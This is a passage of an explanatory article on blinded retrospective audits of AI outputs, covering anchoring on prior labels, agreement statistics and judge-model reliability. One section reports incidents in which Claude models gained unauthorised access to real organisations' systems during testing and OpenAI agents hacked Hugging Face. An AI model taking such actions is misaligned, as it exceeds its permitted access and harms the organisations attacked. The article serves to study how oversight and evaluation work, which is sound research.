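# Blinded Retrospective Audits of AI System Outputs

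## What is a blinded retrospective audit of AI outputs?

A blinded retrospective audit is a second review of outputs that an AI system has already produced. Reviewers judge the stored outputs again, while the organisers withhold the earlier reviewers' verdicts, scores and comments. Teams usually run these audits when they doubt old results, for example when they no longer trust the "pass" or "fail" verdicts given to chatbot answers or agent transcripts months ago.

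In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public transcripts of computer-use agents (language models that operate a web browser or a desktop by clicking and typing) without running any agent again. The transcripts came from five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and the benchmarks' scoring scripts had marked every one as a FAIL. Two language models read all 150 transcripts and two groups of people read 104 of them. Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the script had not recognised it. One agent, for example, had correctly picked out five book recommendations from a set of posts. In the other 7 cases the task itself was broken. One such task called for the battery level of a virtual machine whose folder of battery readings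 was empty.

Each transcript is a record, which consists of a stored output and the context a reviewer needs to judge it, such as the prompt, tool calls and tool results. Without this context, reviewers can miss errors. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their judge models (language models that score or classify outputs) changed 12 verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of wrongly failed agents they detected dropped from 14 to 8 for one and from 10 to 6 for the other, so the benchmarks would have appeared to have fewer errors.

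The FAIL on each transcript is its prior label, meaning a verdict, score or category that an earlier human or automatic reviewer gave. A marking is any other trace that could sway a reviewer, such as a comment, a highlight, the model's name, a file name or a known outcome. Markings are easy to overlook. In *They Are Not the Same* (2026), which deals with the causes of emotions in dialogue, the second annotators did not see the source labels, final labels, draft proposals, provenance or sampling strata. Sampling strata count as markings because a reviewer who knows that an item came from a group of suspected errors already knows a good deal about it.

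In a blind re-review, the reviewer judges a record without seeing its prior label or markings. Examination boards call this a clean re-mark. In a sighted re-review, the reviewer can see the prior label or markings. The reason for blinding is anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to shift towards a value or verdict the reviewer has already seen. The strength of this effect has to be measured by experiment. To keep reviewers blind, the organisers give each record an anonymous number and withhold the key, a file that links each number to the record's source and prior label, until the new verdicts are in.

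They then check the prior labels against a reference judgment, the best available estimate of the correct verdict. If reviewers disagree, they discuss the case or another reviewer decides, a step called adjudication. The best available estimate can still be weak. For example, for the 46 transcripts that no person read, Dong and colleagues used the verdict that the two language models had agreed on.

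Many audits are only partly blinded. Dong and colleagues hid the reviewers' answers from one another, but the reviewers knew the prior label because every transcript was marked FAIL and the answer categories were explanations of a FAIL. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code patches from AI agents and 47 written by people. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a given patch, which removed an important cue. However, METR told them the prior label, that the patches had passed an automatic grader, because the maintainers had no working test tools.

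### Blinding and independence

An audit can easily have blinding without independence, or independence without blinding, though people often treat the two as one property. Blinding concerns what a reviewer can see, while independence concerns whether two judgments share a source of error.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) gives a clear example of blinding without independence. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must write an input that crashes a program through a known security flaw. Ding and Wu had a language model check twice whether each task's materials were consistent with each other. The model had no access to one round's output during the other, but both rounds used the same model and prompt. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and Ding and Wu point out that this agreement does not measure accuracy, since the model can make the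 same mistake in both rounds.

Two reviewers examined each case in a sample of 90 drawn from the 1,400 labeled cases. They saw the task materials but not the archived labels or the model's reports. After the review, 88 labels stayed the same and 2 changed. In one of the two, the task description named a specific function, but the model had twice counted a leftover flaw in a different function against the task.

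*Benchmark Factory* (2026) has the opposite combination. Three engineers rated an automatic grader's verdicts while reading its reasoning for each one. Engineers and an automatic grader probably have different weaknesses, so there was some independence, but the engineers were not blinded. They called 40 of 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. It is unknown how many of the 40 they would have called correct without seeing the grader's reasoning.

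An audit designed to be blinded may also not be blinded in practice. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the researchers wrote a review prompt that withheld every figure and every earlier verdict, but the working files it listed included two that contained the figures. They conclude that the resulting agreement "establishes nothing". The same pass produced six substantive findings that six ordinary rounds had missed, but the researchers admit that, with a single uncontrolled case, a seventh ordinary round might have done as well. The problem is subtler in *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026). A judge model compared pairs of reasoning traces under masked names, but the team had unblinded earlier results before enlarging the audit, so the people who decided to enlarge it could have seen how it was going. The team therefore declines to describe the audit as fully independent blinding.

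### Re-reading, re-grading and re-running

Take again the agent that found the five book recommendations and got a FAIL. An auditor can do three things with that case.

Re-reading the record means having people judge the stored transcript again, which can show whether the FAIL verdict was right about what the agent did in the original run. Re-grading means having a judge model, or a scoring script for simpler tasks, score the same transcript again. This can show whether the verdict depends on the scorer, and it can be done for thousands of records. Re-running means having the original system attempt the task again and produce a new output, which can show how the system behaves under the conditions of the new run.

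Using a re-run to settle a question about the record is a mistake. The agent may pass today because it did something different this time, so the old FAIL may still have been correct.

Re-grading stored outputs takes few resources, so it is the natural remedy for a faulty scorer. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), the first grader checked whether the expected answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. A second, stricter grader still gave credit to a reply that began with "UNKNOWN" and mentioned the right answer afterwards. The researchers then wrote a third grader with explicit rules and used it to re-grade every stored output, without any new model calls.

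A re-grade shows different things depending on what changed between the two gradings. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the term "trajectory rescoring" for applying a frozen scoring program to stored messages and tool calls. It distinguishes this from two other kinds of replay, which rebuild the benchmark's selection of tasks and its expected answers. Frozen rescoring confirms that a published score follows from the stored transcript, but it would also reproduce any mistake in the scoring program.

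A new judge model can provide a kind of fresh review. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 900 items as harmful, harmless or uncertain without showing it the researchers' manual labels. This was a blind re-grade but, as the paper states, not a second human review.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Auditors commonly report how often two reviewers gave the same verdict. This is raw agreement, and it flatters reviewers whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of records at random, without reading any, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

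kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. The third grader in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* makes a convenient worked example. An earlier audit of 80 items had exposed the bugs that shaped the new rules, so it could not also serve as proof that the rules worked. The researchers compared the frozen grader with a person's verdicts on 120 audited answers, which they did not use for tuning:

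| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Grader: incorrect | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The grader and the person agree on 80 + 38 = 118 of the 120 answers, so observed agreement is 118/120, or 0.983. The grader labels 82 answers "correct" and the person labels 80 "correct", so the probability that both would label an answer "correct" by chance is (82/120) × (80/120) = 0.456. The probability that both would label it "incorrect" by chance is (38/120) × (40/120) = 0.106. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.561, and kappa is (0.983 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) = 0.962.

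The correction for chance agreement can be much larger. The two judge models that read the 150 failed transcripts for Dong and colleagues agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.71. These figures imply chance agreement of about 75%, which was so high because most of the transcripts were genuine failures, and judges that nearly always give the same verdict will usually agree by chance. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59. Their set deliberately included every transcript on which the models had disagreed, so their result describes hard cases and would be a poor estimate of agreement on ordinary ones.

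Neither number measures correctness. If the benchmark's expected answer had been wrong for 20 of the 80 questions in the top left cell, and the person and the grader had both relied on it, both would have been wrong 20 times, but the table and the kappa of 0.962 would not change. The two labels that Ding and Wu had to correct were real shared errors, since both rounds of the model had agreed on them. Disagreement doesn't guarantee that one side is right either. Ding and Wu sent the 107 tasks on which the rounds differed to experts, and in four of them the final decision matched neither of the model's labels.

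Even with good blinding, agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are correct. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026), two PhD-level annotators labelled 207 items without seeing the source labels, and the organisers locked both reviews before comparing them. On one of the questions, the scope of a stored memory, the annotators agreed on 206 of the 207 items. The researchers still don't call this a validity study, because they had no independently adjudicated truth to compare with. High agreement shows that two people can apply the same instructions in the same way, which is necessary but not sufficient for their labels to be correct. Low agreement is in a sense more informative, because it means that somebody is wrong about many records or the instructions are unclear.

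### Who commissions these audits, and for what

"Commission" is often too grand a word, because many of these audits come from people who were using the results and stopped believing them.

AI developers audit benchmarks to decide whether to keep reporting scores on them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks with automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged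 task. They formed a judgment from the task, its tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, so only their initial judgment was blind to it. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. These audits examined the tasks at least as much as the outputs, but their purpose was to decide how much a recorded "fail" shows about a model's ability.

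An audit can have the narrower aim of checking an automatic grader. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that the grader had passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The graders in *Grading the Grader* (2026) made the opposite error. Compared with human labels for 153 tasks, none of them accepted a wrong answer, but the most lenient one could not find the answer in 78 of 94 long-winded first replies.

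In incident investigations, the records are evidence of what a system did, and there may be no pass or fail to correct. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its stored evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 runs, so relevant runs had to be found before they could be judged. Outsiders sometimes do this work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators knew the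 outcome before they opened a transcript, so blinding could not hide it from them.

Academic groups also use audits to test claims that others have published. CyberGym claims that an input reproduces the intended flaw if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu examined 1,286 such inputs from one run and judged that 89 had triggered a different flaw and that 10 lacked sufficient evidence. Counting only the confirmed inputs lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. However, nobody has yet independently validated these judgments, many of which came from a language model.

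In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists re-examined answers on six benchmarks whose low scores suggested that models were weak at physics. One grader had given zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the expected answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. On the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises, the physicists blamed the grader or the benchmark for 148 of 152 apparent errors and the model for four. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a fourth benchmark, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, partly because the corrected version keeps only 116 of the original 202 questions. On these four benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which the scorer had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. Overturning those rejections can only raise a score, just as METR's review of patches that had passed could mostly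 lower one.

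## How much does seeing an earlier label sway a human reviewer?

An examiner who can see that a colleague gave an essay 34 marks will usually give it something close to 34. This matters to examination boards because candidates dispute their results, and the boards must decide what a second examiner should see. Re-marking an essay is much like auditing an agent transcript, though the material is very different. In both tasks, the reviewer has a finished piece of work, a scheme for judging it and an earlier verdict that may be wrong.

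### Re-marking examination scripts

Roger Murphy's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979) reports an early experiment of this kind. According to the abstract on the website of AQA, an English examination board, two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of the same 200 scripts. One hundred copies still carried the original examiners' marks and comments (the sighted scripts), and the other hundred were clean (the blind scripts). Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, gives the results in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015). Sighted re-marks correlated with the original marks at 0.94 and blind re-marks at 0.87. The mean absolute difference, the average gap between two marks regardless of direction, was 2.74 marks for the sighted scripts and 5.51, about twice as much, for the blind ones.

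The two correlations understate the effect. Correlation does not reflect a constant difference in strictness, so a re-marker who gave every script exactly five marks more than the original examiner would still have a correlation of 1. The mean difference is the better guide to whether a particular mark would change if the script were re-marked.

Murphy's sighted and blind scripts were different scripts, so the clean hundred may have happened to be harder to mark. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, removed that doubt. The material was 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English from the GCSE, the examination that English pupils sit at about 16. In each subject, two assistant examiners marked clean copies. Two senior or experienced examiners each marked 100 clean copies and 100 copies that still bore the original marks and comments,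 so the same two people worked in both conditions and every script went through both. These are the results for Classical Greek, which had a maximum of 60 marks:

| Compared with the original mark | Sighted (senior) | Blind (senior) | Blind (assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.67 | 1.97 | 2.16 |
| Exactly the same mark | 50% | 17% | 16% |
| Within one mark | 87.5% | 44.5% | 42.5% |

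English examiners disagreed far more than those in the first row, which Ofqual quotes as if it covered both subjects. On the English paper, which had only 40 marks, assistants' blind re-marks differed from the original marks by an average of 4.49, and senior examiners' by 5.64. When the senior examiners could see the original marks, they matched them exactly on 71 of the 200 scripts.

The English averages are probably the most telling result in either experiment. The original examiners gave a mean of 22.1 marks. The two senior examiners gave 25.3 when they marked blind, so by their own standard the scripts deserved about three marks more. When they could see the original marks, they gave 22.7, which reduced the difference by about four-fifths.

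There is a kinder reading, and Vidal Rodeiro gives it alongside the unkind one. A sighted examiner can see why the first examiner awarded a mark, may notice a feature of the answer that a blind examiner would have missed, and may simply be persuaded. The Greek scripts allow a rough check on how much good this did. If sighted examiners were correcting real mistakes, their marks should match an independent blind re-mark better than the original marks did. The correlation with the senior examiners' blind marks was 0.959 for the original marks and 0.964 for the sighted ones, which is an improvement, but hardly one that would justify a second examiner. (The original marking of the Greek scripts was already good, so there was not much to correct.)

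Neither experiment separated the effect of the marks from that of the comments, so they don't show whether hiding the score but leaving the notes is enough. Vidal Rodeiro cites an earlier observation by Wilmut that annotations steer a second examiner's attention. The second examiner will look hard at whatever the first one underlined and is more likely to overlook whatever the first one overlooked. Auditors are often looking for these oversights, such as a right answer that a grader missed in a long reply.

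The original marks didn't save any time either. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour with or without them, though some had expected the annotated scripts to go faster.

Ofqual found the same pattern in three further studies. Billington's 2012 study is the closest to a spot check on a grader. Senior examiners who monitored junior colleagues, and could see the marks those colleagues had given, appeared to overestimate how accurate they were. Ofqual cautions that closer agreement with the first mark shows that the second mark is less independent, but does not show which mark is more accurate. It examined that question in its own experiment.

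### Reviewing a language model's suggestions

In an AI audit, the earlier label often comes from a machine. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people review labels proposed by a language model. In a preregistered experiment, they collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators ticked every label that applied from a codebook of 20, such as "Employers" for a speaker whose workplace had influenced a health decision. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

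Each annotator worked under one of four conditions:

- In the control condition, there were no suggestions.
- In the text condition, the words "Suggested tags:" followed the excerpt, with the labels that GPT-4 had picked.
- In the disclosure condition, the line read "Suggested tags from AI:" and was otherwise the same.
- In the pre-highlighted condition, GPT-4's labels were already highlighted on the form.

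Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the text condition twice, once with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and once with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston and a codebook of 41 labels.

Uptake is the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose. The control group's rate is the baseline, since its members sometimes chose the same labels without having seen GPT-4's suggestions.

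| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Pre-highlighting produced the 38% in the bottom row, so the form's design made some difference. Uptake of Llama's suggestions was somewhat lower, at 65% with the usual threshold of three.

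People often use majority voting to cancel out errors that individuals make separately, but it makes this kind of error worse because the annotators all read the same suggestion. Suppose that each of five annotators independently accepts a suggestion with the same probability. Raising that probability from 45% to 70% raises the suggestion's chance of winning a majority from about 41% to about 84%. A moderate influence on each person would therefore be enough to produce figures like those in the top row. The real annotators didn't fit this model exactly, since all five agreed more often than it predicts, but the direction of the effect is the same.

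The suggestions didn't speed up annotation. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt in the control condition, 78 in the text condition, 79 with disclosure and 66 with pre-highlighting. Some of the extra time may have gone on an additional question about whether the suggestions were helpful. In the New York experiments, people who had seen suggestions reported significantly more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community, but their actual understanding did not measurably change. Schroeder and colleagues had planted test questions with near-unanimous answers among the excerpts, and annotators failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between conditions. An auditor should therefore put little weight on how confident a reviewer claims to be after seeing an earlier label.

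Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI had almost no effect. They took as long as annotators who were not told, found the tags about as helpful, and still accepted between 81% and 87% of them. Some people in the text condition may have guessed where the tags came from, which would shrink any difference. Even so, warning reviewers that "these verdicts are automatic and may be wrong" looks like a poor substitute for hiding the verdicts.

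Crowdworkers with a vague codebook are probably easy to sway. Schroeder and colleagues say that domain experts might resist better, but the examination results are not encouraging. Vidal Rodeiro's senior examiners were experts with a detailed mark scheme, and in English they largely abandoned their own standard when they saw someone else's marks.

### Why the model's measured score rose

Schroeder and colleagues next used F1 to score GPT-4 against the human labels, as a benchmark builder would. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference labels that the model also assigned), and a perfect score is 1. They computed it once with the control group's labels as the reference and once with labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

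| Label | Reference: control group | Reference: annotators who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, when its reference came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

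Both columns score the same set of GPT-4 labels. The score rose because the reference changed, and the reference changed because the annotators had seen the labels they were supposed to be checking. The rise is therefore circular, and the higher score partly measures how readily people accept what the model proposes. In the extreme case, annotators who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would give an F1 of 1 to any model, even one that chose labels at random.

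Some of the rise may reflect better labels rather than deference to GPT-4. The control group's labels were not a gold standard, because the annotators were not specialists and their agreement in a pilot was low to medium. GPT-4 may have drawn annotators' attention to labels they would have missed, and Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that suggestions teach new annotators the task. But their experiment cannot separate the effect of better labels from that of deference. Doing so would require reference labels from experts who had seen no suggestions, or a condition with deliberately wrong suggestions.

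Seeing earlier labels can affect how common each category appears, as well as scores. In the control group, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common motive for vaccination, with 4 excerpts out of 200. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in text form, it had 19 and tied for second among the personal motives. A health department would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels. An audit that reports the most common kind of failure could have the same problem if its reviewers start from categories proposed by a judge model.

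### What copying does to error detection

A simple model shows why high agreement in a sighted review can be bad news. Suppose that a reviewer copies the prior label with probability c and otherwise judges the record as if blind. Let a be the rate at which a blind reviewer agrees with the prior labels, and let d be the share of wrong prior labels that a blind reviewer catches. A copied label always agrees with the prior label and never catches an error, so:

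agreement = c + (1 − c)a

error detection = (1 − c)d

If c = 0.4, a = 0.75 and d = 0.8, which are made-up but reasonable values, agreement rises from 75% for the blind reviewer to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% for the sighted one. Error detection falls from 80% to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Somebody who judged the two reviews by agreement alone would prefer the sighted one, even though it misses more than half of the errors.

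It helps to put the model into whole numbers. Assume 1,000 records with a pass or fail label, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Blind review | Sighted review |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with prior label | 750 | 850 |
| Disputes prior label | 250 | 150 |
| – wrong labels caught | 80 | 48 |
| – correct labels disputed | 170 | 102 |
| Wrong labels missed | 20 | 52 |

Suppose an adjudicator examines every disputed label and always gets it right. If the true error rate is 10%, the blind review would give an estimate of 8% and the sighted review 4.8%, because the remaining errors are in labels that nobody disputed. The adjudicator could not notice the difference, because 32% of the disputed labels are wrong in each review (80 of 250 in the blind review and 48 of 150 in the sighted one).

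The sighted review disputes fewer correct labels than the blind review, and its verdicts before adjudication are right for 846 records, against 810. Copying the prior labels helps because they are 90% accurate in this example and the reviewer is less accurate than that. It might be reasonable to leave the labels visible when the goal is the best single verdict on each record, but they should be hidden when the goal is to find out how many labels are wrong.

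Rearranging the first formula gives c = (sighted agreement − a) / (1 − a). In Vidal Rodeiro's Greek scripts, the senior examiners gave exactly the original mark 17% of the time when blind and 50% of the time when sighted, so c is 0.40. This matches the made-up value, but the match should not be taken too seriously because c changes with the definition of agreement. If "agreement" means coming within one mark, the figures are 44.5% and 87.5%, and c is 0.77. Examiners who either copied the original mark or judged independently would give the same c under both definitions. The real examiners evidently moved part of the way from their own mark towards the original.

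A partial pull of this sort probably changes pass or fail verdicts mostly in borderline cases, where a small shift is enough. In the model, reviewers also copy wrong labels as readily as correct ones. If real reviewers don't copy absurd labels, they will catch more than 48% of gross errors, and the drop in detection will be concentrated in subtle errors, where a second review is most needed.

### Authorship and known outcomes

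A reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier verdict can still learn a lot from other markings. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) studied one of the most common, the author's name. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people to judge five pairs each, choosing the passage that better matched a given style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction".

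One group saw only the letters A and B. In this group, people chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time. A second group saw true labels, which named Queneau and his translator for one passage and GPT-4 for the other, and the share fell to 47.8%. A third group saw the same labels the wrong way round, so that GPT-4's work carried Queneau's name, and the share rose to 61.5%. The passages were identical throughout. The difference of 13.7 percentage points between the second and third groups means that the labels decided roughly one choice in seven. (Haverals and Martin also tested language models, whose choices moved further.)

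The label "Human-written, by Queneau" presents the author as both human and famous. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on language models. For human readers, the experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift came from a preference for human authors and how much from Queneau's reputation. Either effect would be a problem in an audit, where the label might name a well-regarded model or the reviewer's own employer.

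The effect varied a lot between styles. For the style called "Tactile", the false label raised the share of people who chose GPT-4's version by 33 points over the true one. The effect was reversed for the lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's, and 12 of 31 people chose it with the true label, but only 6 of 33 did with Queneau's name on it. With some 30 people in each group, that difference could be chance. It may well be that a rule people can check by counting makes them less swayed by labels, but "Science Fiction", which has no such rule, showed a small reversal too.

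Knowledge of how things turned out is another marking, and it's harder to remove. It became a practical concern for the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which since 1985 had run a study of malpractice claims that relied on reviewers to say whether care had been substandard. As APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* recounts, the investigators began to ask whether the review process itself introduced a bias. (APSF is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.)

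Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, found that reviewers were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which the patient had been harmed. For each case, they wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or a permanent one temporary. They drew the cases from eight recognised classes of anesthetic complication, so the comparison did not depend on one type of accident.

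The anesthetist in both versions had made the same decisions with the same information, so the severity of the injury should not have affected whether reviewers judged those decisions appropriate. The same could happen with an agent transcript. A reviewer who knows that a deleted file was the only copy will probably judge the deletion more harshly than one who knows that a backup existed, even if the agent had no way to know whether there was one. Investigators of a known incident can't forget the outcome, but they can give an outside reviewer only the transcript up to the moment of the decision and ask for a judgment on that.

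### Assessors who know which treatment a patient received

Medicine also has the best evidence on how a reviewer's hopes can affect a comparison. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed, but only one knows which treatment the patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. These trials concern expectation rather than copying, because the assessors had no earlier verdict to influence them. The closest parallel in AI is an audit that compares two systems while the reviewers know which one is new.

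Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared odds ratios from blinded and unblinded assessors. The odds of failure are failures divided by successes, and the odds ratio is the odds under the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 favours the new treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the treatment exaggerated its apparent benefit by 36%.

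The raw totals show how this came about:

| Failures recorded | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessors | 649 | 686 |
| Unblinded assessors | 421 | 563 |

Unblinded assessors were more optimistic than their blinded colleagues, recording 35% fewer failures among patients on the new treatment and 18% fewer in the control group.

Misjudging very few patients was enough to create the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in a trial would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates. In one trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, that meant two patients out of 140.

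The same arithmetic applies to a comparison of two AI models. Suppose each model produces 100 outputs and fails on 20 of them. A reviewer who knows which model is new passes three of its failures and judges every other output correctly. His verdicts are right for 197 of the 200 outputs, or 98.5%, which would satisfy most checks on reviewer quality. Yet he would report that the new model fails 15% less often than the old one, when their failure rates are the same.

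An auditor can't correct for this bias afterwards by subtracting the average. The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in 6 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor. They suspect that it mixes trials with neutral assessors, who had little bias, and trials with committed assessors, whose bias was well over 36%.

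Most of the outcomes in these trials required judgment, which probably affected the results. The average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the trend was not statistically significant. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also reports exaggerated benefits with unblinded assessors, in separate analyses of subjective outcomes measured on a scale and subjective outcomes recorded as the time until an event. The effect disappeared when researchers combined subjective and objective outcomes (a ratio of 1.01).

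That last figure comes from comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. Such trials differ in many ways besides blinding, so the 21 trials that used both kinds of assessor are stronger evidence than their number suggests. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, rates the evidence that unblinded assessors overstate benefits as moderate certainty when it comes from comparisons within a trial, and low certainty when it comes from comparisons between trials.

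One exception is *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which covers 858 trials and looks at side effects instead of benefits. Trials with and without blinded assessors gave the same estimates of harm overall (a ratio of 1.00) and nearly the same estimates for subjective outcomes (1.01). An assessor who hopes a drug works also has some reason to overlook its side effects, so at least a small difference seemed likely. But this was again a comparison between different trials, so it could have missed a bias that would show up if a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients.

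## How reliable are language models as second reviewers?

A judge model is easier to blind than a person because the organisers control all the text it receives. Under good conditions, its verdicts can be about as reliable as a human reviewer's. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power from some people to others, uses a judge model to classify whether an AI assistant refused. To check the judge, five annotators labelled 60 transcripts without seeing its verdict, the type of request or the name of the assistant model. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

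A test of sixty transcripts is small, and "did the assistant refuse?" is an easy question for an audit. Audit conditions are often worse than those in the test. The old verdict may still be in the prompt, the judge may be a newer version of the model that gave the old labels, and it may decline to judge some records.

### Judges that can see an earlier score

Judge models mostly see old scores by accident. In many automated pipelines, a judge scores a draft, the system sends it back for revision if the score is too low, and the judge then scores the new draft with the old score still attached. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the old score.

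GPT-5.2 wrote five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers, all of middling to good quality. Eight other models scored these 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. They scored the same texts under three prompts. The first gave no information about earlier attempts, the second described the text as a revision, and the third also included an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Each model scored each text 100 times per prompt at each of four temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

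This is how the full block of metadata changed the results, compared with no metadata:

| Judge model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
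| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only just for Gemma and the largest Llama. The two increases in acceptance could be noise. Model size doesn't predict how much a judge's scores will change, since the smallest Llama's scores changed most and the middle one's least. None of the eight models is current, so the table can't show how much the scores of a judge released this year would change.

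"Anchoring" may not be the right word for all of this. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and which one they used made almost no difference. An anchored judge would have scored the text lower after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. GPT-4.1 behaved more as if any failing score were a sign that something was wrong with the text. On one of the summaries, however, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, so the text received nearly 0.8 more after a 3.9 than after a 1.0.

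The design doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the prompt that included it also contained the attempt number and had a different layout. Isolating it would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. More importantly for auditors, the experiment can't show whether an old "pass" makes a judge more lenient. Every prior score was a failing one, because accepted texts don't return for revision in the pipeline that the experiment imitates.

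A judge that gives some weight to a prior score is no longer an independent check, but doing so isn't necessarily unreasonable. Nobody told the judges that the scores were random, and a real prior score usually contains some information.

### Real errors and random ones

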